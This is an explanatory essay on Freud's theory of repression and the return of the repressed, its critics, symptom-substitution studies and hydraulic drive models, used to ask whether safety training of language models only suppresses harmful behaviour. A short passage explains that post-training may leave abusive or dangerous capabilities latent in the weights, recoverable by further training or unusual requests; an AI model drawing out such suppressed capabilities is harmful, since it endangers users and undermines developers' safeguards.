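# Freud's repression and the return of the repressed as a model of suppressed drives in AI

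## What Freud claimed, and how the question reaches AI

Repression, in the psychoanalytic theory of Sigmund Freud (1856–1939), is the unconscious exclusion of an idea or impulse from awareness because it would cause distress. Freud, a Viennese neurologist, held that the excluded material survives outside awareness, keeps pressing for expression, and returns in altered form as a symptom, a dream, a slip of the tongue or a habit. He called this the return of the repressed. In 1914 he described the theory of repression as the cornerstone of psychoanalysis, the treatment and theory of mind that he founded. Its standing has since fallen, even among analysts. In *Repression*, Akhtar (2020) says the concept is now at the periphery of psychoanalytic theory and considers this a mistake.

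Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, train them out of unwanted behaviour, such as abusing users or explaining how to make weapons. Some writers on AI suspect that this training only suppresses the behaviour, which will later return, and some of them have lately used Freud's terms to explain why. Whether Freud's concept of repression supports this suspicion depends on what he claimed, which changed over thirty years, and on how much of it is true of people.

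### Memories that come back as symptoms

In his 1896 paper *Further Observations on the Defense-Neuropsychoses*, Freud reported on thirteen patients with hysteria, a diagnosis that then covered paralyses, pains and fits for which doctors could find no bodily cause. He said he had found sexual abuse in early childhood in all thirteen cases. He argued that the abuse made the patient ill only years later, when a new event revived the memory. The patient was by then sexually mature, so the memory stirred far stronger feelings than the abuse had at the time. The patient pushed the memory out of consciousness, and symptoms appeared in its place.

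Freud described a longer course for obsessions. A child takes part in a sexual act. Around sexual maturity the memory becomes a source of self-reproach, and the young person represses both the memory and the reproach. Scrupulousness and shame take their place. The person then seems healthy for as long as the defence holds. When it fails, the memory returns, always in altered form, as a compromise between the repressed idea and the forces repressing it. He thought that something in the present replaces something in the past, and that something harmless replaces something sexual.

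His example was an eleven-year-old boy who could not sleep without a fixed ceremony. The boy had to tell his mother everything about his day. The carpet had to be free of scraps, the bed had to stand against the wall with three chairs in front of it, and he had to kick out a number of times and then lie on his side. Freud learned that a servant had assaulted the boy at bedtime years before, and he read the ceremony as precautions against her. In his reading, the chairs barred the way to the bed, the kicks pushed her off, and telling his mother everything reversed the secrecy the servant had imposed. Freud wrote that such a compulsion fell away once the patient recovered the childhood memory behind it.

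Freud postponed the proofs to a later publication. His reading of the ceremony is neat, but he already knew of the assault when he matched each detail to it, and a different history might have fitted the chairs and the kicking just as well.

### From events to wishes

Freud soon revised the theory. In 1897 he told his friend Wilhelm Fliess in a letter that he no longer believed childhood abuse lay behind neurosis in general, and he later taught that most of the childhood scenes his patients reported had not happened as they described them. He kept the idea of repression, but by 1909 he held that what a patient repressed was typically one of the patient's own wishes.

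In *Five Lectures on Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1909) explained to an American audience how he had arrived at the idea of repression. He had given up hypnosis because he could hypnotise only a fraction of his patients. Instead, he assured them that they knew what they said they had forgotten, and that it would come to them when he laid his hand on their forehead. Memories did come, but he felt something working against him, which he called resistance. He inferred that the force now opposing remembering must be the same one that had caused the forgetting. He called that earlier act repression and took the existence of resistance as proof of it.

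That step is weaker than he made it sound. A patient may fail to produce a memory because there is none, or may dislike the doctor's insistence. In his next lecture Freud admitted that insisting had brought up the right memory only the first few times; after that, patients offered ideas which they themselves rejected as wrong. He took these ideas to be distorted substitutes for the right one, and supposed that stronger resistance distorted them more. Freud (1922) gave doubters a better answer in *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis*, the English edition of lectures he delivered in Vienna during the First World War. He observed that a patient's objections to the treatment grow as a painful topic approaches, peak while it is being discussed and fade afterwards, and that the same man will take up and drop the same criticism many times. This is some evidence that a motive drives the objections,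 although Freud himself decided which topics were painful.

One case from the American lectures shows the whole sequence. A young woman had lost her father after helping to nurse him. Her elder sister married, and she grew fond of her new brother-in-law in a way that passed easily for family affection. Then the sister fell ill and died while the young woman was away. At the bedside, she briefly had a thought that Freud put into words as "Now he is free and can marry me." The thought revealed a love she had not known of, and it revolted her. She repressed it at once and fell ill with severe hysterical symptoms. In treatment, she turned out to have forgotten the bedside scene altogether. She remembered it with violent emotion, and by Freud's account she became healthy.

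The woman repressed a wish because it clashed with her moral standards. No outside event forced the wish on her, though her sister's death brought it to the surface. In the 1896 version of the theory, the repressed material was the memory of an assault, a finished event, and it lay inactive until a later experience revived it. A wish can stay active for as long as it is unfulfilled, so once Freud had replaced memories with wishes, he had a reason to expect constant pressure.

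Freud illustrated this by asking his listeners to imagine a man disturbing the lecture with laughter and shuffling feet. Three or four strong members of the audience remove him and set their chairs against the door to keep him out. The expulsion represents repression, and the chairs represent resistance. Outside, the man shouts and bangs on the door until he is a worse nuisance than before. The president of the university, Stanley Hall, then plays the physician's part by going out to talk to him, vouching for his conduct and bringing him back in. The analogy conveys persistence and pressure well, but it leaves out disguise. Everyone in the room knows who is banging, whereas Freud's patients did not recognise that their symptoms had anything to do with a wish.

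### How exclusion works, and how it fails

Freud's 1915 essay "Repression" gives the most systematic version. According to *Return of the Repressed*, an entry in the online psychoanalysis encyclopedia No Subject, the essay divides the process into three phases. The first is primal repression, in which an idea that represents a drive never gains entry to consciousness and the drive stays fixed to that idea from then on, according to the definition quoted in Cahiers pour l'Analyse's *Repression*. A drive, for Freud, is a lasting internal source of motivation, such as sex or aggression, that exerts constant pressure. The second phase, repression proper, removes from awareness later thoughts that have become connected with the original idea. The third is the return of the repressed. Freud insisted that symptoms come from this last phase, so repression that worked perfectly would leave no sign.

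Bibliomania's *Repression*, a study guide to Freud's essay, points out that satisfying a drive is always pleasurable, which makes it hard to explain why anyone would repress one. Freud's answer was that satisfaction can also cause distress, because it conflicts with a person's other aims and standards, and that repression follows when the distress would outweigh the pleasure. Hunger and pain do not lead to repression, however severe they become. A person also cannot run away from a drive as they could from an outside danger, because its source is inside them.

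The exclusion then has to continue, and Freud thought the counterforce that maintains it uses psychic energy for as long as the repression lasts. He took the notion of psychic energy from the physics and physiology of his day. In his Vienna lectures, he compared the arrangement to a pair of rooms. Impulses crowd together in a large ante-room, which is the unconscious. Next to it is a smaller reception room, where consciousness sits as a spectator. A door-keeper ("watchman" in other translations) stands on the threshold, inspects each impulse and turns back those he disapproves of. He may stop an impulse at the door or throw it out after it has entered; Freud thought the difference unimportant. An impulse that gets past him is preconscious, which means that it is not yet conscious but can catch the spectator's eye. Freud told his students that the picture was crude and even incorrect, but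 that it must come close to the real state of affairs.

Freud held that a repressed impulse can still be expressed through a different idea or act, one that resembles it enough to carry it but too little for the person to recognise it. He called this a substitute formation, and a neurotic symptom is one kind. In the American lectures he explained why symptoms last. Because the person does not recognise the substitute, the defence that expelled the original impulse does not work against it, and the distress that repression was meant to prevent soon attaches to the substitute as well. A short conflict is replaced by an illness with no natural end. Freud also thought that a symptom gratifies the wish a little, as a dream does. He counted reaction formation, the display of an impulse's opposite, among the defences too.

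In a passage of his last book, *Moses and Monotheism*, quoted by No Subject, Freud listed three conditions under which repressed material gets through. The force holding it back may weaken, as it does in illness and sleep. The drive may grow stronger, as at puberty. Or a recent experience may resemble the repressed material closely enough to awaken it. Freud added that the material still comes out distorted in all three cases. He also described repressed impressions as "virtually immortal", because time alone does not wear them away. In *New Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis*, Freud (1933) compared the repressed to a foreign country inside the mind, with the symptom as its representative before the ego. The ego is the part of the mind that deals with the outside world and carries out the repressing.

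### The revision of 1926

For most of his career Freud thought that repression caused anxiety. Sexual excitation that could not find its normal outlet turned into anxiety, so on this account a patient's anxiety was a direct expression of a blocked drive. Freud (1926) reversed this in *Inhibitions, Symptoms and Anxiety*, arguing that anxiety causes repression. Freud Museum London describes anxiety in the later theory as a signal that arises in the ego. When the ego detects that an impulse would lead to danger if it went further, such as punishment or the loss of a parent's love, it produces a little anxiety as a warning, which prompts it to repress the impulse.

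The change gave repression a clearer motive, since in the revised account people repress to avoid a danger they unconsciously foresee. It also weakened one piece of evidence for the rest of the theory. If anxiety is a warning, a patient's anxiety no longer shows that blocked excitation is pushing toward release. Freud still held that repressed material persists and returns.

### Repression and suppression

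In everyday speech, people repress a yawn or an angry reply, and they know they are doing it. Psychologists call this suppression, the conscious effort not to think, feel or show something. Simply Psychology's *Repression as a Defense Mechanism* gives the textbook distinction between suppression and repression in Freud's sense, which happens without the person's knowledge. Afterwards, the person does not know that anything is missing.

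These terms can mislead in older writing. In *The Repression of War Experience* (1918), W. H. R. Rivers, who treated officers with war neuroses at Craiglockhart War Hospital near Edinburgh, complained that his colleagues used one word for both the voluntary effort to put something out of mind and the state of inaccessibility that might result. He called the effort "repression" and the state "suppression", the reverse of modern usage. One of his patients, following the advice of everyone he had consulted, kept busy all day to avoid thinking about the war, but the memories crowded in as soon as he went to bed. Rivers advised him to stop trying to banish them and talked his experiences over with him. That night the man slept better than he had for five months, and he eventually returned to duty.

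This is different from a return of the repressed, though it looks like one. Rivers pointed out that such patients could call up the painful memories at any moment. Nothing had become unconscious, and the memories of the war came back undisguised. With no untreated patients for comparison, nobody can say how much of the recovery came from giving up the effort to avoid the memories and how much from a sympathetic doctor. The case does suggest that trying hard not to think of something can backfire, and a person can believe that without accepting any of Freud's theory.

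Freud told his Vienna students that when a person consciously considers and condemns an impulse, it loses its energy and stays behind as a harmless memory. But if the person represses it, it keeps its energy and leaves no memory. He therefore did not think every impulse people refuse comes back to trouble them. He hoped treatment would help patients consciously condemn a repressed wish, accept it in whole or in part, or turn it towards a higher aim, which he called sublimation.

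### Five claims

Freud presented all this as one theory, but it contains at least five claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. The exclusion has a motive. A person loses sight of the idea because it would cause distress, and ordinary forgetting or inattention would not have done the same.
2. The excluded material persists. It stays intact for decades, and the passage of time does not weaken it.
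3. It presses continually for expression, so that keeping it out takes constant effort. A memory could easily meet the second claim and fail this one, by lying in storage and doing nothing.
4. It returns in disguise. The symptom, slip or dream bears some resemblance to the original, yet the person does not recognise it. This is the hardest of the five to test, because a loose enough standard of resemblance will connect almost any symptom with almost any wish.
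5. Making the material conscious removes the symptom. Freud's own record was mixed even in 1896. He reported that a woman of thirty-two lost her hallucinations once she had recalled sexual relations with her brother in childhood, and a footnote to the case adds that her illness later grew worse and undid what he called a meagre success.

Anyone who expects a suppressed tendency to break out again is relying mainly on the second and third claims. A return is possible if the tendency merely persists, but it is likely only if there is also pressure.

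### How the question reaches language models

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Training changes the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next become slightly more probable. The collection includes recipes and court judgments, but also insults, swindles and instructions for committing crimes, and a model that predicts it well has to be able to continue all of these. A freshly pretrained model given the opening of an abusive letter will probably continue the abuse.

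Post-training is the further training that turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. A common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model learns from these choices to score new answers as people would. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many versions subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their values before this step. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that scores highly but reads badly. Developers also use scores from other AI systems, or automatic checks of whether code runs. By the end, the model's answers rarely contain abuse or instructions for committing crimes.

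When training makes abusive answers rare, the model may still be able to produce them. The training score depends only on the answers, and two quite different sets of weights could give the same polite ones. The weights that made abuse possible may have changed so much that the ability is gone, or they may be nearly unchanged while other changes steer the model away from abuse on the requests people usually make. The second outcome is plausible because post-training has generally used far less text than pretraining and the penalty for drift favours small changes, though this does not establish it. Ordinary conversation with the model cannot show which outcome occurred, so researchers have to train it further, give it unusual requests or examine its weights.

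In a model, "suppressed behaviour" means behaviour that training has made rare, although the weights may still hold what is needed to produce it. People understandably compare this to Freud's repression, or to the "shadow" described by his one-time follower Carl Jung. The training procedure makes plausible only something like Freud's second claim, persistence. Freud explained the pressure by a drive that never stops, but a model's weights stay the same after training until somebody trains it again, and no urge builds up in them between conversations.

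## Clinical cases and the charge that the theory cannot be refuted

Freud's evidence for repression came almost entirely from treating patients. Nobody can observe a repressed impulse, not even the person who has it, so he had to infer it from what patients said and did. He explained this method in a 1906 lecture to law students, which appears in his *Collected Papers, Volume II* (1924).

The students were trying out a word-association test in mock trials. An examiner calls out a list of words, some of them connected with the crime, and the suspect answers each with the first word that comes to mind. A guilty man may betray himself by an odd answer, a long delay, or a different answer when the examiner repeats the list. His answers to the next few words may also be affected. Freud told the students that he had been looking for such signs in his patients for more than ten years, though a hysteric,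 unlike a criminal, does not know the secret he is hiding.

Freud asked patients to say whatever came into their heads, a procedure called free association. But they held back thoughts they called unimportant, irrelevant or meaningless, and he treated each objection as evidence that the thought belonged to the repressed material. He read pauses in the same way, even when the thought that followed seemed harmless and the patient did not know why he had hesitated. He took unusual wording as a sign of a second meaning. If Freud did not know where to begin with a dream, he had the patient tell it again and started from the parts that had changed.

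A magistrate who uses a word-association test already knows the details of the crime and can give the same list of words to people known to be innocent. If they hesitate as often as the suspect, the test is worthless. Freud had no such check and did not know the repressed idea in advance, and people pause for many reasons.

Freud also held that every dream fulfils a wish, although many dreams are plainly distressing. He explained these by distinguishing what the dreamer remembers from the dream's hidden content, which he said contained the wish. Grünbaum (2012), in *A century of psychoanalysis*, objects that the theory determined the result in advance, because Freud selected the patient's associations that led to a wish and then reported the wish as a discovery.

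Case reports are still useful because they can suggest causes that nobody had thought of, and one well-documented case can refute a claim about all patients. But they are weak evidence that one thing caused another, because they do not show what would have happened otherwise. *Adolf Grünbaum* (Von Eckardt, 1983) recounts an example from Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh. Someone with a cold who drinks a lot of coffee for two weeks will probably have recovered by the end, but so will someone who drinks none. Similarly, when a patient recalls a painful scene and then recovers, we cannot tell whether the recall caused the recovery without looking at patients who recalled nothing.

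### The drowning and the rescue

The best-known objection to Freud is that no patient could ever have proved him wrong. In his lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) traced this objection to Vienna in 1919, when he was helping Alfred Adler, a former follower of Freud, in clinics for working-class children. Popper described a case that he thought did not fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said that his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

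Popper illustrated the problem with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. He said a Freudian can explain the first man by repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other), and the second by sublimation towards a higher aim. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory could not explain.

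He contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that starlight would bend as it passed the sun. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse in 1919 and found the predicted shift in their apparent positions. If they had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that could have failed.

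A theory that predicts both an outcome and its opposite carries no such risk, and neither outcome supports it. An observation supports a theory when the theory gave people a reason to expect it that they would not otherwise have had. If a theory makes the rescue more likely, it must make the drowning less likely, so a drowning would count against it. A theory that fits both equally well gives no reason to expect one over the other, so watching what the man does cannot help us judge whether it is true.

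Grünbaum thought Popper's example was a bad one. According to Von Eckardt, he argued that both kinds of men exist, so a good psychology should be able to explain both. Inventing the repression or the sublimation afterwards, without separate evidence, would be a fault, but Popper had not shown that Freud's theory allows this more freely than physics does. One made-up example also cannot show that no possible observation would conflict with the theory. In *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis* (2009), Grünbaum added that Popper had taken his own inability to imagine contrary behaviour as proof that there could be none.

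These replies work against the claim that nothing could refute Freud, but they do less against a narrower complaint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1959 that Freud's statements are so loose that it is often impossible to tell what follows from them. An analyst needs some way to tell a man who has repressed from one who has sublimated before either man acts. Two other philosophers, Wesley Salmon and John Hospers, answered on Freud's behalf that a whole pattern of behaviour can count against a diagnosis even if no single act can. Unconscious hostility to a father may show itself in many ways, but the list is finite, and if a patient shows none of them, the analyst should drop the diagnosis. This defence is reasonable if someone writes the list down beforehand and does not add to it later.

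### A case that seemed to contradict the theory

Freud sometimes said what evidence would count against his theory. By 1915 he held that people with paranoia are struggling against a homosexual attachment, and that the imagined persecutor is someone they love or once loved. Together these claims imply that the persecutor must be the same sex as the patient. A lawyer then brought him a case that seemed to contradict this, a woman of thirty who believed that a man was persecuting her.

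She worked in a large institution and lived with her mother. A colleague had persuaded her to visit his rooms. While they were lying together, partly undressed, she heard a knock or tick from the direction of the writing desk. Afterwards she passed two men on the stairs, one carrying what looked like a wrapped box. She concluded that the box was a camera, that the tick had been its shutter, and that her lover had arranged for someone to photograph them.

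There was no sign of another woman in the story. Freud wrote that the simplest course would be to abandon the theory, or to suppose that the woman was right that there had been a photographer. He did neither and asked to see her again.

At the second interview she said that she had visited the man twice and had heard the noise on the second visit. The day after the first visit, he had come to her office to discuss business with the head of her department, an elderly woman with white hair like her mother's. When she saw them whispering, she became convinced that he was describing the visit and that the two were lovers. He talked her out of it, and some weeks later she went back to his rooms. Freud decided that the department head stood for the mother, which made the original persecutor a woman, as his theory required. He also suggested that there had been no noise, and that the patient had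 felt a throb of sexual arousal and taken it for a sound outside her. He admitted that he could not prove this.

The case gives some support to both sides. Freud recognised that an observation contradicted his theory, which he could not have done if the theory were compatible with everything. Grünbaum cited the paper as evidence that Freud was willing to question his theories. But Freud's way of resolving the contradiction made the theory harder to refute. If a superior at work can stand for a parent, and a delusion can move from a woman to a man, an analyst who keeps asking will find a suitable first persecutor for almost anyone. In this case, Freud himself cast the older woman as the persecutor, though the patient had not accused her of persecution.

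Larsson (2024), writing in a Swedish philosophy journal, goes further and suspects that Freud made the case up. He points out that the patient in Freud's earlier paper on screen memories was Freud himself, as analysts acknowledged in the 1950s. This shows that Freud could invent a patient, but it is weak evidence that he invented the woman with the lawyer.

Grünbaum did not think clinical evidence could settle the matter. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he recalled proposing to test the paranoia theory epidemiologically, by comparing rates of illness in whole populations. For instance, if people repress homosexual wishes because of social condemnation, paranoia should become rarer where that condemnation fades.

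### Suggestion and the argument from cures

Grünbaum argued that the theory is testable but that Freud's evidence for it is poor, largely because patients pick up what their analyst expects. Freud at first insisted to patients that a memory would come. Later analysts did not, but they still offered interpretations and showed more interest in some associations than in others. A patient may then produce fitting dreams or agree to an interpretation in order to please the analyst, and with enough encouragement some people remember events that never happened. Popper had raised the problem too. He quoted a passage in which Freud allowed that the analyst's suggestion might lie behind most of the dreams that are useful in treatment, but denied that this made the results less reliable.

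Freud had an answer to the charge of suggestion, and Grünbaum took it seriously. Grünbaum called it the tally argument, because Freud had said that an interpretation works only if it tallies with something real in the patient. No Subject's *Adolf Grünbaum* traces it to a 1917 lecture called "Analytic Therapy". Its two premises are that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis, and that no treatment succeeds without this insight. If both are true, every patient who recovers in analysis must have received broadly correct interpretations, so the recovery is evidence for the theory behind them.

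The argument would answer the worry about suggestion if the second premise were true. But Freud needed to show that neurotic patients do not recover by themselves or under some other treatment, and Grünbaum found that he had not. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes the long-standing objection that repression and insight may have nothing to do with the success of treatment. A patient who spends several hours a week with an attentive doctor, expecting to get better, may improve whatever the doctor says. *An Evaluation of Adolf Grunbaum's Critique of Psychoanalysis* accepts that Freud's argument fails and that his treatment may have worked as an unintended placebo.

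Some recent analysts, including Stephen Mitchell, have replied that Grünbaum's criticism no longer applies to them because they do not claim to uncover hidden contents in a patient's mind. That may be a sensible way to practise, but it also means that their successes cannot support Freud's claim that such contents exist.

### Cioffi's charge and the defence

The philosopher Frank Cioffi thought that Popper and Grünbaum were both asking the wrong question. In *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, published by Butterflies and Wheels, he points out that astrology is testable, and has failed its tests, but nobody concludes from this that it is a science. He accused Freud of reporting confirmations he did not have, and illustrated this with a story about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-time head of the FBI. Before tapping a suspect's telephone, Hoover would supposedly prepare two verdicts, "subversive" in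 case the suspect said something incriminating and "cunning subversive" in case he did not. Cioffi objected to Hoover treating an innocent-sounding call as proof of guilt, though he did not think such a call should have cleared the suspect.

In Cioffi's view, Freud did the same when he wrote in the case of Dora, a young woman with hysteria, that he never found anything but sexuality at the root of a neurosis, without saying what finding something else would look like. In an earlier paper, which Von Eckardt summarises, Cioffi listed the methods he thought Freud used to escape refutation. Freud would state a claim narrowly, then broaden it when contrary evidence appeared. He would welcome outside evidence at first, such as observations of children, but insist that only material from analytic sessions counted if that evidence went against him. He also had so many mechanisms that he could connect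 any symptom with any cause.

Grünbaum reread the passages Cioffi relied on and concluded that Cioffi had misread Freud. In 1895 Freud had stated what finding would refute his account of anxiety neurosis, and in 1897 he gave up his theory that childhood abuse caused hysteria and listed his reasons. The philosopher Clark Glymour found a refutation in Freud's case history of the "Rat Man", a patient with obsessions. The best evidence about the man's life contradicted what Freud then believed about the sexual origins of the illness. Examples of Freud changing his mind did not persuade Cioffi. He wanted evidence that new observations had caused the changes, and that they could also lead Freud to revise doctrines as central as the Oedipus complex.

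Analysts have often defended the theory by appealing to experience that outsiders lack. Freud wrote that no report could reproduce the conviction that an analysis gives its participants. This may well be true, but people can be equally convinced of ideas that came from suggestion. The philosopher B. A. Farrell made a more modest case in the 1960s. He called psychoanalysis a protoscience, a speculative theory that went far beyond its evidence but had organised a great deal of material and was worth testing. On that view, researchers should look for a prediction that behaviour outside the analyst's control could contradict.

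### Removing the symptom and leaving the impulse

Freud's theory seems to predict that removing a symptom without addressing the repressed impulse behind it will lead to a new symptom. In the theory, the symptom partly expresses the impulse, which never stops pressing and so should find another outlet. Psychologists call this symptom substitution. From the 1950s, many analysts warned that it would happen to patients of behaviour therapists, who treat a fear or habit directly without looking for anything beneath it.

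Those therapists mostly did not see symptom substitution. Tryon (2008), in *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, writes that psychologists abandoned the question without answering it, partly because substitution did not seem to occur and partly because they thought it too hard to study, but he argues that it is testable. Researchers have looked for it in anxiety disorders, bedwetting, bulimia and conversion disorder, the modern name for bodily symptoms of the kind Freud called hysterical. Peterson, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated With Behavior Therapy*, found little evidence of substitution in these studies, although most of the studies were small. On closer reading, the few reported instances looked more like relapse, in which the old symptom returns.

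One of the better studies, a randomised trial from 2014, compared psychoanalytic psychotherapy with cognitive behavioural therapy for bulimia. After two years, the patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy were doing better and showed no sign of substitute symptoms. The result also counts against the tally argument, because these patients recovered without the kind of insight that Freud thought indispensable.

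Peterson and colleagues carried out the largest test they knew of in people with tics, using data from two earlier trials. Tics are sudden movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat-clearing, so an observer can count them. The 228 participants, children and adults, were randomly assigned to eight sessions of behaviour therapy or supportive therapy over ten weeks. In behaviour therapy, they practised a movement incompatible with each tic. Supportive therapy gave them information and a chance to talk, but no advice on controlling tics. Assessors who did not know which treatment a person had received recorded any bothersome new tics.

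New tics appeared in 62% of the behaviour therapy group and 55% of the supportive therapy group, a difference that could easily be chance. The average number of new tics per person was almost identical, at 1.25 and 1.26. Yet behaviour therapy had worked much better. In the original trials, 45% of those who received it improved clearly, compared with 13% of those who received supportive therapy. If suppressing tics pushed them into new forms, the group that improved more should have gained more new tics. People in the behaviour therapy group also did not gain more new tics when a treated tic disappeared. The children's anxiety, low mood and obsessive symptoms became milder under both treatments.

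One result in the same data could be mistaken for substitution. Across both groups, 51% of people who lost a tic in the first five weeks also gained one in that period, compared with 36% of people who lost none. Peterson and colleagues attribute this to the natural course of the disorder, in which tics come and go. Someone whose tics change often will both lose and gain more of them. Without the supportive therapy group for comparison, a therapist who saw a head jerk vanish and an arm twitch appear could reasonably have concluded that the twitch had replaced the jerk.

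A committed Freudian can still object that tics may not express repressed impulses, or that ten weeks may be too short for a substitute to form. Peterson and colleagues also concede that a strict test would have compared behaviour therapy with psychoanalysis. The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a substitute. To test for one, researchers have to list a patient's symptoms before treatment, set a period within which a new one must appear, and show that new symptoms are more common than the disorder's ordinary fluctuations would produce. Freud's theory does not specify how soon a substitute must appear or what form it must take. A cough, a quarrel with a spouse or a fear of lifts five years later might all qualify, and if nothing happens the analyst can say that the patient has resolved the conflict or that the symptom was never of the right kind. Tryon proposes a research design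 for establishing beforehand which symptoms are psychoanalytic, so that a failure to find substitutes would count against the theory.

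## Energy models of drives and why they were abandoned

Analysts who expected a new symptom to replace an old one assumed that a blocked drive builds up pressure until it finds an outlet. Psychologists call such theories energy models, or hydraulic models, because they treat motivation like water in a tank. Freud held such a theory throughout his career, and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz later built a similar one for animals. Most researchers in animal behaviour gave up such models in the 1950s and 1960s, after finding that animals often did not behave as the models implied.

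### Excitation that has to go somewhere

Freud worked out the idea in 1895 in *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, a manuscript he never published. In it, he tried to describe the mind entirely in terms of nerve cells and a quantity, Q, that distinguishes an active cell from one at rest. His basic rule was the principle of inertia, which the encyclopedia entry *Principle of (Neuronal) Inertia* defines as the tendency of nerve cells to rid themselves completely of the energy they receive. In a reflex, for example, a pinprick sends excitation in from the skin, and the excitation leaves through the muscles that pull the hand away.

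Hunger is different, because excitation from inside the body continues until the person does something specific, such as eating. That action takes energy, so Freud added a principle of constancy, by which the system holds its excitation at a steady level instead of emptying itself. A blocked drive should therefore build up pressure. If the body keeps supplying excitation while repression closes the normal exit, the level rises, and the excess has to leave by another route, such as a symptom.

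Freud later dropped the nerve cells but kept the quantity, which became psychic energy. Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and Loss*, pointed out that nothing in Freud's early case studies required this concept. Bowlby, himself a psychoanalyst, thought Freud had borrowed it to make his psychology resemble physics. Physicists can measure energy by the work it does, but no analyst had proposed a comparable measurement for psychic energy. An analyst who calls a patient's drive strong is judging from the same behaviour the drive is meant to explain.

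### Lorenz's reservoir

Lorenz was a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. He came to think that each instinctive movement has its own supply of energy. *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks* (Vicedo, 2009) compares his model to a reservoir that fills until a releasing mechanism opens it. In Lorenz's version, water runs steadily into a tank with a spring-loaded valve. A weight pulling on the valve represents the triggering stimulus, such as the sight of a rival. The water pressure and the weight together open the valve, so the fuller the tank, the weaker the stimulus needed. The water flowing out represents the behaviour, which stops when too little water is left to hold the valve open.

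If the tank gets full enough, the pressure opens the valve with no weight on it, which Lorenz called a vacuum activity. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, gives the example of a bird that makes its insect-catching movement when there is no insect. Lorenz introduced the notion in 1932 to argue against psychologists who explained instincts by the animal's goals, since a bird snapping at nothing achieves no goal. The notion also fit the tank model well, although an observer can rarely rule out that the bird saw a speck of dust.

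Freud thought that energy could pass from one idea to another, whereas Lorenz thought each movement had its own supply. The theories still looked alike, and Vicedo shows that Lorenz and American child analysts drew on each other's authority after the Second World War. Their agreement was weak evidence that the energy existed, because neither side had measured it.

### Two ways to build a nest

Suppose a bird's tank gains two units of nest-building energy an hour, and the bird uses one unit for each twig it places. The sight of twigs opens the tank's valve, which stays open until the tank is empty. The valve also opens without twigs if the level reaches 40 units. The bird starts with an empty tank and spends ten hours without twigs, so the level reaches 20. When twigs appear, the bird places 20 and stops, ignoring the little energy that flows in while it works.

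A second bird works by feedback, like a thermostat. It compares its nest with a standard of 20 twigs and adds twigs whenever the nest falls short. After ten hours without twigs, this bird also places 20 and stops, so an observer could not tell the two birds apart. Their behaviour differs once somebody changes the waiting time or interferes with the nest.

| Situation | Bird with a tank | Bird with feedback |
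|---|---|---|
| Ten hours without twigs, no nest | Places 20 twigs | Places 20 twigs |
| Fifteen hours without twigs, no nest | Places 30 twigs | Places 20 twigs |
| Ten hours without twigs, then twigs and a finished nest | Places 20 twigs | Places none |
| Someone removes the nest just after the bird finishes | Places none at first, then one every half-hour | Starts again at once and places 20 |
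| Twenty hours without twigs | Makes building movements with nothing in its beak | Waits for twigs |

Waiting makes the first bird increasingly likely to act, whatever is happening around it, but has no effect on the second, whose nest stays 20 twigs short. Some feedback systems also produce a stronger drive over time, however. An animal loses water all day, so heavy drinking after a day without water fits both models. An experimenter could tell the models apart by putting water into the animal's stomach through a tube. If drinking draws on its own tank of energy, the tank is still full and the animal should drink as much as it would have without the tube. If the animal is responding to its lack of water, it should drink less.

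### Behaviour that ends without draining

Birds stop building when the nest is complete and soon start again if somebody takes it away. Bowlby thought it unlikely that a fresh supply of energy would arrive just when the nest disappeared. He made the same point about a baby who stops crying when his mother comes into view, cries again when she leaves, and may do this several times in a row.

Beer (1964), in *Ethology*, reports that several researchers in the early 1950s had also found that many sequences of behaviour ended when the animal met a particular pattern of stimulation, even if it had not performed any final, energy-consuming act. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used an experiment on flies to show how such a system could work. A fly turns to follow vertical stripes that move across its view. When the fly turns, stationary stripes cross its view in the same way, but it does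 not react to them. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suspected that the fly's nervous system compares the input from its eyes with the input the movement should produce, and corrects any difference. The usual explanation had been that movement switches the reflex off.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees and glued it in place, which swapped the positions of its left and right eyes. If the fly's own movement switched off its reflex to turn with a moving scene, the swap should have made no difference. Instead, whenever the fly moved, it spun in small circles until it was exhausted, because each correction increased the error and triggered another correction. The experiment was about steering, so it could not show that hunger or aggression works the same way, but it gave ethologists a tested alternative to the idea that behavior drains a store of energy.

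Two critics did the most to undermine Lorenz's theory. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked it in 1953, mainly for treating instinctive behaviour as independent of experience. He cited experiments on pecking in chicks and parental behaviour in rats, which indicated that interaction with the environment helps to form movements that ethologists would have called innate. His argument did not refute the tank model itself, since an animal could in principle have a tank for a learned movement, but it weakened the idea that each instinct is a ready-made unit with its own supply of energy.

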